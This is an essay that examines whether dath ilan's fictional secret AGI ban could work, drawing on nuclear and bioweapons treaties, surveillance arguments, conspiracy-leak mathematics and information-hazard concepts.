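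Dath ilan acted generations before it had such models, while very few people knew there was anything to research. But its secret project weakens its own ban. Each time the researchers find a more efficient method, they reduce the number of chips a traitor would need, and dath ilan has to trust all of the people it has working on AI, who are a fifth of its smartest. MIRI's treaty would ban everyone from looking for these methods, including secret government laboratories.

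### What earlier bans achieved

History has no example of everyone permanently giving up a technology that they all could have used to great advantage. There have been partial successes and one major case of cheating.

Nuclear arms control is the closest precedent for MIRI's treaty, which borrows much of its structure from nuclear agreements. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there could be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. Today there are nine. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties, and international inspectors monitor more than 700 declared sites. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea withdrew, tested a bomb in 2006, and has continued its weapons program despite sanctions.

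The world has so far survived these failures because one more country with a few bombs usually deters its neighbours rather than destroying them. Scher and colleagues think a single failure of a ban on superintelligence could be fatal. Nuclear inspectors also have an advantage that AI inspectors would lack, because the amount of highly enriched uranium they treat as roughly enough for a bomb, 25 kilograms, doesn't shrink every few months.

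The Soviet biological weapons program shows how well a government can cheat on an arms treaty. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon greatly expanded its program, employing tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, an organization that pretended to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected the program but got detailed inside evidence only when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the program's existence in 1992.

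This case casts doubt on the hope, which Scher and colleagues share, that foreign intelligence services would notice a large secret project. It can't show how well inspections work, because the convention had no inspectors. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The same history is mildly encouraging for dath ilan, because a government was able to run a huge secret laboratory for almost two decades, and dath ilan has no foreign country for its scientists to defect to.

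Human cloning is a more hopeful case. Scottish scientists announced the first sheep cloned from an adult cell in 1997, and Chinese scientists cloned monkeys by a similar method in 2018. Dozens of countries prohibit cloning people, and there is still no credible report that anyone has done it, even though no binding worldwide treaty forbids it. But there was never much to gain, since a cloned baby would take 20 years to grow up and would give its country no military advantage. Most people also found the idea repellent from the start.

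Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, argues in her 2022 essay "Let's think about slowing down AI" that people exaggerate how inevitable new technology is because they overlook the technologies that societies have declined. Her many examples include geoengineering, genetic modification of people, and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills around 500,000 people a year. American regulators blocked human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Some of these technologies would have been very valuable, and different countries avoided them without agreeing to.

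Grace's list is good evidence against the claim that somebody always builds whatever is profitable, but weaker evidence that a ban could be permanent. The restriction on strep A vaccines lasted less than 30 years, and many of the other restraints on her list depended on public disgust or cautious regulators, either of which can change. Molecular biologists at Asilomar in 1975 agreed not to do some of the riskiest experiments with recombinant DNA, but the authorities relaxed most of the resulting rules within a decade as fears faded.

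Treaties between rivals can also end quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to give up a whole class of nuclear missiles indefinitely. The United States withdrew in 2019, saying Russia had cheated. Together, these cases make a delay of decades plausible, but none comes near the reliability dath ilan would need.

### Whoever has the fastest computers

The reader who doubted that dath ilan could enforce its norm against pornography also objected that the society couldn't have held back computing in a free market, because the company that makes the fastest computers drives the others out of business. Someone would always make faster ones unless everyone agreed not to, and such an agreement would be hard to arrange without anyone noticing.

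Dath ilan has one government and no outside competitors, so if Governance limits the speed of chips everywhere, a company gains nothing by designing a faster chip that it can't sell. People in dath ilan also habitually take the Keepers' warnings seriously, which makes an illegal market less likely. Hiding the idea of AGI is a harder problem than stopping the chips.

The reader's objection applies fully to rival states. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, they might gain a couple of years. A lasting halt would require everyone to join and stay in.

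Countries would be more tempted to leave an agreement to halt AGI research as time passed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the world's stock of computing power as doubling every six months. If that continued during a five-year halt, the stock would grow about a thousandfold, and a country that broke away could use its share immediately. MIRI's treaty would allow limits on chip production for this reason.

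In the same model, AI developed at full speed goes from automating the work of programmers to surpassing the best human experts in about 18 months, and the second half of that progress takes only three months, so others might have little time to react. Under MIRI's treaty, a country that wants to withdraw must give a year's notice and surrender its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable, but a country that had decided to race would have strong reason to ignore both requirements.

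Dath ilan's ban has no other parties who could withdraw from it, so it is more likely to end through a leak from the project or a change of mind among its leaders. If each of the Nine Legislators serves for ten years, the Keepers have to persuade about 90 people in a century, and any one of them who disagreed strongly enough to go public could end the secrecy.

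## Surveillance, world government and who watches the guardians

Dath ilan's plan makes it hard to correct the Keepers if they are wrong about AGI. It calls for surveillance of the whole planet under a single government, and only the Keepers and the people they brief know the reasons for it. A Legislator who goes public is a traitor if the Keepers are right, but may be the only person able to correct them if they are wrong.

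Yudkowsky doesn't think milder measures would be enough. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan quotes him as saying that no law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for long on a planet full of computers, unless he had magical powers or "an utterly unshakeable regime". Dath ilan has something close to such a regime, so the stories also have to explain why its people can tolerate it.

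### The case for watching everyone

The best-known argument for a government this strong is Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). Bostrom, a philosopher who has also written about superintelligence, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are helpful inventions, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

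He imagines, for example, that physicists had discovered that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, dath ilan's population of one billion would include 1,000 such people. For a 90 percent chance of stopping them all, the police could have at most about a one in 10,000 chance of missing each one.

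Police on Earth mostly catch people after a crime, which would be too late. Bostrom therefore considers preventive policing, and in his extreme version everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones. Software checks the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that if this cost $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1 percent of the world's income. He adds global governance to deal with dangers from states, such as weapons that give an advantage to whoever strikes first.

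Bostrom offers this as one consideration in favour of such powers and doesn't reach a final verdict. He warns that even if governments build a surveillance system in advance and leave it switched off, it is a risk because somebody could switch it on.

As the Keepers understand it, AGI could kill everyone even if nobody wanted it to, which would make it an unusual black ball. The police would have to stop would-be murderers and also the far larger number of people who believe their AGI would be safe.

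Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has probably given the best recent reply. In "My techno-optimism" (2023), he argues for speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as vaccines and secure software, so that people can survive dangerous inventions without a central authority watching everyone. In a 2025 sequel, "d/acc: one year later", he proposes an emergency brake for AI. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a permission every week. The same signatures would cover every chip in the world, so no one could shut down a rival's chips while keeping their own running.

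Buterin's brake is much less intrusive than a surveillance necklace, but it works only while AGI requires large numbers of specialized chips, and better algorithms keep reducing that number. There is also no obvious defense against a hostile superintelligence. If the Keepers are right about AGI, Bostrom's argument is the better one in the long run, but the people under surveillance can't check whether they are right.

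### A government that never ends

In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks what ended the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century. Nazi Germany lost a war. In the Soviet Union and China, the most brutal leaders died and their successors lost some of their faith. Freer and richer countries abroad helped by showing everyone, including those successors, that people could live better. A world government would have no such neighbours, and Caplan worries that future rulers could also use technology to live longer or to screen out potential rebels.

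Bryan Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. His estimate drops to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25 percent if it falls to one. Cheap genetic screening for personality would raise it to 10 percent if governments regulated the screening extensively. He admits these are guesses, but they are relevant to dath ilan, which has a single government that pays for the traits it wants in children.

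Dath ilan isn't totalitarian. Its cities can experiment with different customs, and voters can drop a Delegate at once. But Caplan's argument is about what later leaders might do with the same powers.

If permanent tyranny would be as bad as extinction, Caplan's figures imply that replacing many countries with one government is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least about 25 percentage points. Yudkowsky thinks Earth will almost certainly perish, so he could accept that trade. Someone who thinks AGI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone should refuse it, because a world government could lower that risk by at most 10 points.

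The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace give a reason to doubt that a tyranny would last so long. In "Spirals of Delusion" (2022), they argue that autocrats lack honest feedback because frightened people hide what they think. An AI trained on what those people do and say will repeat the ruler's assumptions back to him, and he will make bigger mistakes. This is a good objection to Caplan's longest time spans, but it is weaker for dath ilan, where prediction markets could give a tyrant the honest information that dictators on Earth lack.

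### Keepers inside the army

Most of the safeguards Yudkowsky gives dath ilan are meant to stop a leader who wants power. Keepers who are sincere but wrong about AGI would be a harder test. They might fear it too much, and Civilization would give up generations of progress for nothing. Or they might trust an alignment solution that doesn't work, and everyone could die when they switch the AGI on.

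The Keepers and Governance are supposed to restrain each other. Keltham explains in his lecture that the head of the military reports both to the Chief Executive and to a Keeper who has sworn an oath. If the Chief Executive and the Legislators ordered the army to crush all resistance, its head could refuse, and the Keeper could prevent them from responding with dismissal, demotion or a pay cut. The politicians would be furious, but people hire Keepers because Keepers do what they promised even when it makes others angry.

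Keltham realizes that the Keepers could also use this post to control the army through what he calls "talk-control", apparently a kind of persuasion that most people can't resist. He decides not to worry, reasoning that corrupt Keepers would use a hidden agent instead of one with an official title. That may be true, but Governance would still have no defence against the persuasion itself.

Dath ilan's counterpart of Leo Szilard told the Keepers about nuclear weapons first, so she evidently trusted them more than the politicians. Her choice makes sense if she thought a politician might rush to build a bomb. But it also gave the Keepers time to settle on a recommendation before any elected official knew there was a decision to make. The real Szilard hoped to train a self-renewing elite of his own, according to Palladium's *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021).

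The Keepers and the Nine Legislators stopped restraining each other on AGI once the highest Keeper had convinced the Legislators. Sincere Keepers are especially likely to convince the Legislators because they have no guilty secret to find. The Legislators could still look for errors in the argument, but to do that well they would need their own AGI experts whose careers didn't depend on the Keepers, and the stories don't mention any.

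### Rehearsing a revolution

Every year, dath ilan holds a festival of overthrowing the government, which serves as a serious drill. In some years, people must defeat a "Hypothetical Corrupted Governance Military". In others, the soldiers refuse to fire on civilians, and people must organize a working government by the end of the day without trusting the Network, the politicians or the "Very Serious People".

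Keltham explains that a government can mistreat people until revolting costs them less than putting up with it, so practice that makes revolutions cheaper should also make governments behave better. The drill also helps people estimate the cost of a revolution, which is about 5 percent of a year's output, or twenty days' income for everyone. At that cost, a revolution is justified if it ends a policy that wastes 1 percent of output every year and would otherwise last more than five years.

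Children also learn how to escape a tyranny. *David Udell's Shortform* quotes a conversation from *Project Lawful* about a city with a pharaoh, where people must kill anyone who talks of removing him, and anyone who fails to kill such a person. Everyone obeys because everyone else does. Keltham thinks that trained ten-year-olds would wait for the next eclipse or earthquake, when a tenth of them would yell "NOW!" and the rest would join in moments later. An eclipse can serve as a Schelling point, a choice people converge on without communicating because it stands out to them all. This plan is a fairly good answer to Caplan if people already want to rebel, because no censor can block an eclipse.

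Nobody in dath ilan would want to rebel over a mistaken ban on AGI, because the public can't see the losses it causes. Suppose moving a fifth of the smart people to the secret project reduces output by 3 percent. After two years, the loss would exceed the cost of a revolution. But the public believes those people burned out or retired, and has never seen the medicines and machines they would have invented.

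A revolution probably wouldn't correct the mistake. The new government would hear about AGI from the same Keepers and would likely make the same decision. If it refused to listen to them, it might lift the limits on computing without knowing why they were there, which would be disastrous if the Keepers had been right.

### Visible bets and honest Keepers

Markets that the Keepers may trade in are flagged, and people can see when the Keepers have bet against a proposal. When Keltham considers whether "Hypothetically Corrupted" Keepers could be steering Civilization, he looks for signs of a plot in their bet against computer lessons. This is a reasonable way to look for Keepers who want power, but it won't detect well-meaning Keepers who have misjudged computers.

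Keltham could learn more from a record of which warnings turned out to be correct, but there won't be one if Governance refunds the bets on proposals it drops. Yiling Chen and colleagues proved in "Decision Markets with Good Incentives" (2011) that traders in such markets reliably have reason to be honest only if the decision-maker sometimes chooses at random. If Governance ignored one warning in 50 at random, 500 warnings would produce about ten tests. It could let a single city teach the extra computer lessons and see whether people regretted them, but it couldn't test AGI itself this way because one unlucky draw might kill everyone.

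The Keepers' honesty doesn't help much here either, because honest people can still be mistaken. Their agreement would be more convincing if they had reached their views separately. Suppose each of nine Keepers has a 10 percent chance of being wrong about AGI. If their errors are independent, the chance that most of them are wrong is less than one in a thousand. If their shared training makes them all right or all wrong together, that chance is still 10 percent.

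Readers can easily forget this because they know that Yudkowsky wrote the Keepers and thinks well of them, but dath ilani can't rely on his opinion. A commenter on *review planecrash*, a LessWrong review of *Project Lawful*, remarks that Yudkowsky writes worlds where his own worldview wins.

### Who could find out

Researchers on the secret project are the most likely to discover that the Keepers are wrong, because they know the whole argument and can test parts of it on small systems. But they can't publish what they find, and people who thought the danger was exaggerated would be less willing to give up their careers for the project. If the project loses its sceptics early, the remaining researchers will agree with one another more than the evidence warrants.

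An outsider could also work it out. Ozy Brennan's *dark ilan*, fan fiction outside Yudkowsky's canon, follows Vellam, a cheese inspector of average intelligence who deduces that AGI is possible. He keeps this to himself for two years, then tells the Keepers and moves into the Basement of the World, the secret AI laboratory. There he notices that AGI can't explain everything the Keepers hide, and confronts one of them. Keepers in this story swear never to lie but may mislead, so when she avoids saying he is wrong, he concludes that he is right. She then makes him a Keeper.

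The story soon turns into a joke about magic and intelligent cats, but its recruitment policy is plausible, because a secret AI project would badly want people who could discover AGI on their own. The policy would also mean that anyone who learned enough to criticize the Keepers from outside would soon be working for them.

Experts on Earth were wrong about secret evidence before the Iraq war. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them thought it was rebuilding its nuclear program. Much of the evidence about mobile biological laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who later admitted making it up. The State Department's intelligence office rejected the nuclear claim, and specialists at the Energy Department doubted important evidence for it. They could disagree because they worked for separate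 departments and had access to the secrets. Their objections didn't prevent the war, but officials who wanted a second opinion could have found one.

After the invasion, inspectors searched Iraq and found neither the stockpiles nor a revived nuclear program. For AGI, the equivalent of that search would be to build one. Overly cautious Keepers may never run the experiment that would prove them wrong, while overconfident Keepers will learn of their mistake only when it is too late to fix.

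### When to trust a secret argument

In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five things a layperson can examine: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree, what people who assess experts think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records. If the arguments are secret, the other evidence has to be stronger.

Secrecy also makes it harder to use new evidence. Udell points out that people who can't inspect an expert's reasoning can't work out how new observations should change the expert's conclusion. For example, if dath ilan's self-driving cars ran for decades without a serious accident, an ordinary citizen couldn't tell whether the Keepers should worry less about thinking machines.

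People could reasonably defer to such experts if the experts had a good record on similar questions and nothing to gain from being believed. An independent reviewer, with a reason to look for faults and the power to stop the plan, would also need to examine the full argument. The experts' permission would have to expire unless the reviewer renewed it, because the public wouldn't know when the case for the plan had weakened.

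The Keepers have little to gain from frightening people, as the highest Keeper showed by dying for her proposal. Their record on ordinary questions is excellent, though nobody has a record on AGI. The stories describe no independent reviewer or expiry date for the plan. Ordinary regulations lapse unless a Legislator reads them aloud, a check that can't be applied to a secret plan. Dath ilani leaders therefore had good grounds to approve the plan for, say, ten years, but much weaker grounds to approve it for generations.

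Dath ilan could fix part of this without telling the public. Since 2015, the American court that approves secret surveillance has been able to call on lawyers with security clearances to argue for privacy. The Nine Legislators could similarly appoint fifty reviewers to attack the Keepers' case for the plan and report only to them. If the project already employs 200,000 people, this would increase the number who know the secret by only 0.025 percent.

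## How dath ilan hides the idea of AGI, and whether it could

Fifty extra reviewers would make little difference to a secret that so many people already share. But besides keeping its researchers quiet, dath ilan has to keep everyone else from thinking of AGI themselves, which a clever person can do without meeting anyone from the project.

### The Great Screen

Citizens of dath ilan know that their leaders put the old books and cities out of reach. They call this the Great Screen, but they don't know the reason for it.

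Some facts about the distant past remain public despite the Screen. In *Project Lawful*, Keltham gives a chemistry lecture that leads up to fire, and asks his students what people in dath ilan did with this "terrifying principle" after discovering it. One student guesses that they blew up their enemies. Keltham says this is possible, but it was so long ago that nobody knows. He does know that fire is older than the human species, because the basic facts of human evolution are public in dath ilan. He knows almost nothing about what happened between the first humans and his own time. He can explain the periodic table, but he presumably doesn't know who worked it out or when.

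People in dath ilan also don't discuss minds far more capable than human ones, although their schools teach most of the mathematics needed to speculate about them. Teaching it gives the secret project recruits who already understand most of the problem, but it also leaves every graduate only a step or two of reasoning away from the secret.

Readers have inferred from hints in *Project Lawful* that the Screen's purpose was to destroy common knowledge about AI, so that the secret laboratory would have time to work on alignment. Brennan's fan fiction "dark ilan" gives the most explicit version of this reason. In it, a Keeper explains that the main danger is people learning how quickly computers are supposed to improve, not learning that a thinking machine is possible. Ordinary dath ilani think that computers get smarter slowly or not at all, and they would learn otherwise from a history book.

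It makes sense to hide how fast computing improved. On Earth, a dollar buys roughly 37 billion times as much computing as it did six decades ago. Anyone who sees that trend will wonder what computers could do after another 20 years of it. Someone who grew up after dath ilan's computing stalled, and has never seen the trend, has much less reason to wonder.

But the Screen makes forecasting harder. One reader imagined a gentler dath ilan that hides history only from children, so that they can practise forecasting by betting on which events really happened. Another pointed out that the dath ilan of *Project Lawful* has put away most of the data for such a game. Adults also have hardly any cases to count if they want to estimate how often governments turn tyrannical or how long bans on a technology last. Anyone who can open the archives has a large advantage over everyone else.

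The Screen is also useful to Yudkowsky as a novelist. After Keltham leaves Cheliax for another country, Osirion, he reads in a library that other inhabited worlds exist and that nobody in Golarion trades with them. He finds this bizarre, since a wizard could surely carry 100 pounds of spellsilver, a metal used in magic, one way and bring back 100 pounds of diamonds. Someone who had read Earth's history would have been less surprised to find people passing up a profit. The Osirians explain that nobody can aim the teleportation spell at a planet they know nothing about.

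### The gap in Keltham's education

Keltham guesses that the Screen hides gods from dath ilan. If so, somebody would have had to keep the physics behind gods out of every textbook. He sees how much work that would take, but he doesn't dismiss the idea, because the Screen itself took work on that scale.

He is also puzzled that he knows of no standard speculations about "hypothetical superagents". If only one person in a million had written an essay about them, a population of a billion would have produced 1,000. A well-read teenager who has never heard of one has some reason to suspect that authors have agreed not to write such essays, or that somebody removes them.

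So complete silence about AI is a clue, but Keltham notices it only in Golarion, just as the narrators of 2014 and 2021 noticed it only on Earth. People rarely notice that a topic is missing until something brings it up, and dath ilan takes care that nothing does. The gods also mislead Keltham slightly, because they make a superagent seem like something to pray to rather than something to build.

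One reader added that these narrators are average people. The average person on Earth hasn't heard of many important ideas that specialists discuss quietly, such as iterated embryo selection, a proposal to breed several generations of embryos in a laboratory. So an average citizen's ignorance is weak evidence about what the cleverest people in dath ilan know. Thousands of them may have thought of AGI and decided not to mention it.

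### Two governments that deceive Keltham

Keltham is wondering what his own government hid from him, while the government of Cheliax is hiding much more. The students in his class are playing gentler versions of themselves. During the chemistry lecture, he jokes that dath ilani four-year-olds master all this in minutes, and that the ones who fail become the next day's lunch. A student called Peranza wishes he wouldn't make jokes like that, and asks a classmate by magical message whether "alterPeranza", the character she is playing, would say so. The classmate says no, since the real Peranza minds the joke only because she wants Civilization to be different from Cheliax.

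Cheliax doesn't always need to lie to mislead Keltham. In an exchange quoted on TV Tropes, Carissa suggests putting Asmodeus in touch with dath ilan, so that its people's souls can be collected when they die instead of ceasing to exist. Keltham is delighted, because he doesn't know what Hell is like.

In both deceptions, the government chooses what Keltham can read and uses people's work for purposes hidden from them. Keltham teaches chemistry to a country that means to conquer its neighbours, and dath ilani who look for mistakes in published decision theory may be checking the AI project's foundations. Both deceptions also need people to play a part. Dath ilan's researchers, for example, have told their friends that they burned out or retired.

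Dath ilani know that the Screen exists and that the Keepers have secrets, so they can allow for their own ignorance, which Keltham can't do in Cheliax. But dath ilan also lies, as Cheliax does. A fake retirement is a lie, and so is the claim that the lessons are only about aliens.

A better test is whether the people being deceived would consent if they knew everything. Keltham wouldn't, since Cheliax hides Hell from him because he would stop helping if he understood it. Most dath ilani probably would, because the secret protects them and their frozen relatives from a danger they would also want to avoid. The Keepers are used to thinking this way. When they bet that people will later vote that a policy was a bad idea, they are predicting what citizens will think once they know more.

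However, a government that judges itself by this test will usually decide that it passes, and the Keepers' society also trains the people whose consent they are imagining. The Keepers could check by asking the researchers, especially those who worked out the secret before being told. The answers would lean in the Keepers' favour, because people who object to the secrecy are less likely to come forward. Consent would also depend on the Keepers being right about AGI, since people who would accept a lie that saves their lives may not accept one that only delays progress by several generations.

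Secrecy may have another drawback. A dath ilani who discovered one great secret might reasonably start to doubt everything else, as Keltham's later behaviour suggests. In Osirion he has trouble believing that anything around him is real, and prices that would once have horrified him feel like money in a computer game.

### How long two million people could keep quiet

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, gives a formula for how quickly a large conspiracy should leak. He wanted to show that plots such as a faked Moon landing would have come out long ago. The chance *L* that someone in the group has exposed the secret after *t* years is:

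L = 1 − e^(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

*N* is the number of people who know, and *p* is the chance that each of them gives the secret away in a year, on purpose or by accident. The formula treats φ, the chance of at least one leak in a year, as the average number of leaks per year.

Grimes estimated *p* from three American scandals. Edward Snowden revealed the National Security Agency's internet surveillance program, PRISM, after about six years. In the Tuskegee study, health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis for about 25 years. The FBI kept using unreliable forensic methods for at least six years after its managers knew about the problems. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and he counted everyone on each organization's staff as a conspirator, including 30,000 people at the NSA.

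That gives a *p* of 4.09 in a million for PRISM, 4.20 for Tuskegee and 245 for the FBI. He used the lowest value to favour the conspirators. Even so, a group that wants no more than a 5 percent chance of exposure in a century can have at most 125 members.

Dath ilan's project would have two million members if it employs a fifth of the cleverest 1 percent of the population. Applying the formula to it requires several assumptions:

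- The project stays the same size, because recruits replace the people who leave.
- Every member knows enough to give the secret away.
- Dath ilani are exactly as discreet as the staff of the NSA.
- Each member's chance of leaking stays the same over time and doesn't depend on what the others do.
- One leak is enough to end the secret.
- Nobody outside the project works it out.

On these assumptions, φ is about 0.9997. The chance of exposure is 63 percent after one year and 95 percent after three, and the chance of staying hidden for a century is far below one in a trillion.

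Three years is an overestimate. Two million people who each have a 4.09 in a million chance of leaking per year should produce about eight leaks a year. But φ is a probability and can't be greater than 1, so the formula never allows more than an average of one leak a year, however large the group. If dath ilani were about 60 times as likely to leak, as people at the FBI laboratory were, the formula would still give three years.

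Using shorter steps mostly removes this problem. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, ran the calculation week by week for an imaginary plot among 2.1 million telecoms workers. It had an even chance of exposure within five weeks and a 95 percent chance within 20. The table compares the yearly formula with a version in which leaks can happen at any moment:

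| Who counts as smart | Size of project | Average leaks per year | Years to 95% exposure, yearly formula | Time to 95% exposure, leaks at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 200,000 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 3.7 years |
| Top 1% | 2 million | 8 | 3.0 | 4.4 months |
| Top 10% | 20 million | 82 | 3.0 | 13 days |

The original paper also contained a different mistake, which affected groups that shrink as their members die. Its curves showed the chance that a secret had already come out rising and then falling again. A commenter on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, compared this to dead patients springing back to life. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced φt with the total of φ over the whole period:

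L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ φ(s) ds)

With this change, the chance of exposure can only rise. The correction doesn't change the result for a group of constant size, so it makes no difference to the secret project.

It would matter more for the Great Screen. Everyone old enough when the books disappeared remembered some history, and these people died off over the following century. Some of them must have talked. But the Screen can survive many small leaks, because a child won't learn how fast computers improve from a grandmother's story about an old king.

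### Whether one leak is enough

The philosopher Hagen objects in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that the estimate of *p* comes only from secrets that came out. Nobody can count the ones that didn't, so the true rate may be lower. The three cases also have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers, for example, published their results in medical journals, so their study was not a typical conspiracy.

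Another of Hagen's objections makes dath ilan's secret look even harder to keep. He doubts that all 30,000 NSA employees could have exposed PRISM. If only 1,000 could, each of them was about 30 times as likely to leak as the formula implies. Counting whole staffs makes people look more discreet than they are, and in dath ilan's project all two million people know they are hiding something.

But a dath ilani researcher who joined the project because she thinks AGI could kill everyone has a better reason to keep quiet than the people who exposed the three scandals. Hagen cites the philosopher M Dentith, who points out that those people weren't conspirators. They worked nearby, found out what others were doing, and objected.

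Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre of the Second World War, is a closer match. About 10,000 people worked there by the end of the war, most of them knew only their own part, and nearly all approved of the purpose. The British public didn't learn what they had done until 1974. At the rate of 4.09 in a million, a group that size would have about a 30 percent chance of keeping a secret for 29 years, so Bletchley's secrecy was impressive but doesn't prove that the rate is much too high. In a single century, dath ilan's project would need to keep its secret for almost 700 times as many person-years. For an even chance of no leaks in that time, each member's yearly chance of leaking would have to be about one in 290 million.

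Dath ilan may not need to prevent every leak, though. John Cairncross passed secrets from Bletchley to the Soviet Union during the war, but the public still heard nothing. People may also refuse to believe a leak. Hagen's example is Lloyd Jowers, who confessed to a small part in the assassination of Martin Luther King and implicated government agencies. A civil jury agreed, but the government rejected the story and the press paid it little attention.

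Dath ilan can rely less than an ordinary conspiracy on people disbelieving a leak. A dath ilani who hears that a computer could think better than people already has most of the education needed to see why that might be true, so the leaker's credibility hardly matters. By contrast, a listener can't check a rumour about an assassination just by thinking about it.

How far a leak spreads depends mostly on how many others each listener tells. If people who hear the idea pass it on to 0.9 others on average, a leak to one person reaches about ten people and then dies out. Eight leaks a year would reach about 80 people, whom the Keepers could probably find and recruit. If the average is 1.1, some of the leaks will keep spreading until a large part of the population has heard the idea.

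### The people who work it out

Readers who defend the secrecy think dath ilan's culture could keep that average low. One of them had thought the silence was the least realistic part of the setting, but changed his mind while writing a comment about it. He argued that if intellectuals widely understood that some subjects shouldn't be discussed in public, even people on the fringes would go quiet. Another reader couldn't see how a culture that repairs itself through openness could also contain a conspiracy to hold back technology, and suggested the joke might be that an AGI had already taken over.

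Openness and secrecy can coexist if people trust the Keepers to say which subjects are off limits. Someone who comes up with the idea of AGI will then take it to the Keepers before telling anyone else. Once she has joined the project, she can discuss it freely.

We can use Brennan's story to estimate how well this would have to work. In Brennan's version of the Basement, one resident in ten worked out the secret independently, which would be 200,000 people in a project of two million. If they stay for 40 years on average, about 5,000 new ones must arrive each year. If they typically wait two years before reporting their discovery, as the cheese inspector Vellam did, about 10,000 unidentified people outside the project know about AGI at any time.

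Over a century, half a million people would make the discovery. For an even chance that none of them ever publishes it, each would need less than about a one in 700,000 chance of doing so. These odds depend on the least cooperative people, even though the public's cooperation can make an average person far less likely to gossip. One person who believes everybody has a right to know could reach millions of readers before the Keepers noticed. Recruitment doesn't help with that person, who has no wish to join. The Keepers would have to use surveillance to find and delete the message quickly, and rely on readers to report it and not copy it.

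### Why hide all of history?

In "dark ilan", the one in ten who discover AGI create a further problem for the Keepers, because people who have uncovered one conspiracy tend to look for another. Every ten-year-old in the story learns that Keepers constantly face false accusations of conspiracy. Vellam realizes that teaching this would also be convenient for the Keepers, since it encourages people to dismiss their own suspicions.

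He argues that hiding ancient history seems pointless when the public has self-driving cars, computer vision and programs that trade in prediction markets. These are much stronger hints that a thinking machine is possible than anything in ancient history, such as whether people discovered fire before agriculture. The Keeper answers that the real danger is the speed of progress in computing.

Vellam replies that the faster computers improved, the shorter their history is and the less of the past anybody needs to hide. He thinks hiding the century before the computer, or perhaps two, should be enough. The Keeper says that AI isn't the only threat, and mentions engineered pandemics and nanotechnology. Vellam doubts that people were developing those when they invented writing. The Keeper suggests that he doesn't know enough about AI strategy to judge.

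He has noticed other oddities that AGI doesn't explain. Civilization rehearses for an alien invasion every year. Merrin, the emergency medic, trains at great public expense, and 83 percent of what she trains for has never happened. Nobody publishes the shipping routes, so he assembled them himself and found that ships avoid one triangle of the Pacific.

The Keeper finally admits that the universe is full of unaligned superintelligences. People throughout history made bargains with them, and one of them ran a country for 200 years. Because the evidence is spread throughout the past, the Keepers had to hide all of history. AGI was the smaller secret. People can learn about it without much harm, and the Keepers use it as a test of character. The Keeper's explanation is close to Keltham's guess about gods.

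The superintelligences are a joke, but Vellam's objection to the usual explanation is good. If keeping a secret requires hiding only two centuries of history and somebody has hidden several thousand years, there is probably another reason. Brennan's Screen is slightly stricter than Yudkowsky's, since Vellam learned about human evolution only after he entered the Basement, while Keltham has always known about it. Even allowing for that difference, the hiding of all recorded history still needs an explanation.

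The Keeper could have given better answers that didn't involve aliens. If only the last two centuries were missing, people would know where to look for the secret, and could guess from earlier trends what happened next. Old books may also contain the idea itself. The ancient Greeks told stories about Talos, a bronze giant that guarded Crete, more than 2,000 years before anyone built an electronic computer. These are reasons to hide more than Vellam thinks necessary, although removing a few old stories would take less work than closing every old city.

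The simplest explanation is that Yudkowsky wanted characters who had never read about a badly run society. If dath ilan had hidden only two centuries of its history, Keltham could have studied thousands of years of tyrants, wars and religious persecution, and he might then have recognized what Cheliax was within a day.

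## Information hazards in real debates about AI

Nobody on Earth can close old cities the way dath ilan did, but people who fear AGI still have to decide what to publish about it. Many of them describe the problem using the term "information hazard", which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone else cause it.

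Bostrom's paper catalogues such risks and doesn't try to weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that is enough to guide a capable person, such as using nuclear fission in a bomb. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public. There are countless ways to do harm, so anyone who singles out an effective one saves an attacker a long search.

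In AI, people have proposed hiding three different things:

| The secret | Bostrom's term | Nearest equivalent in nuclear physics |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is possible and could be dangerous | Idea hazard | A chain reaction could power a bomb |
| How to build it | Idea or data hazard, depending on the detail | Which materials work in a reactor |
| A particular model, or a dangerous thing it can do | Mostly data hazard | The blueprint of a finished bomb |

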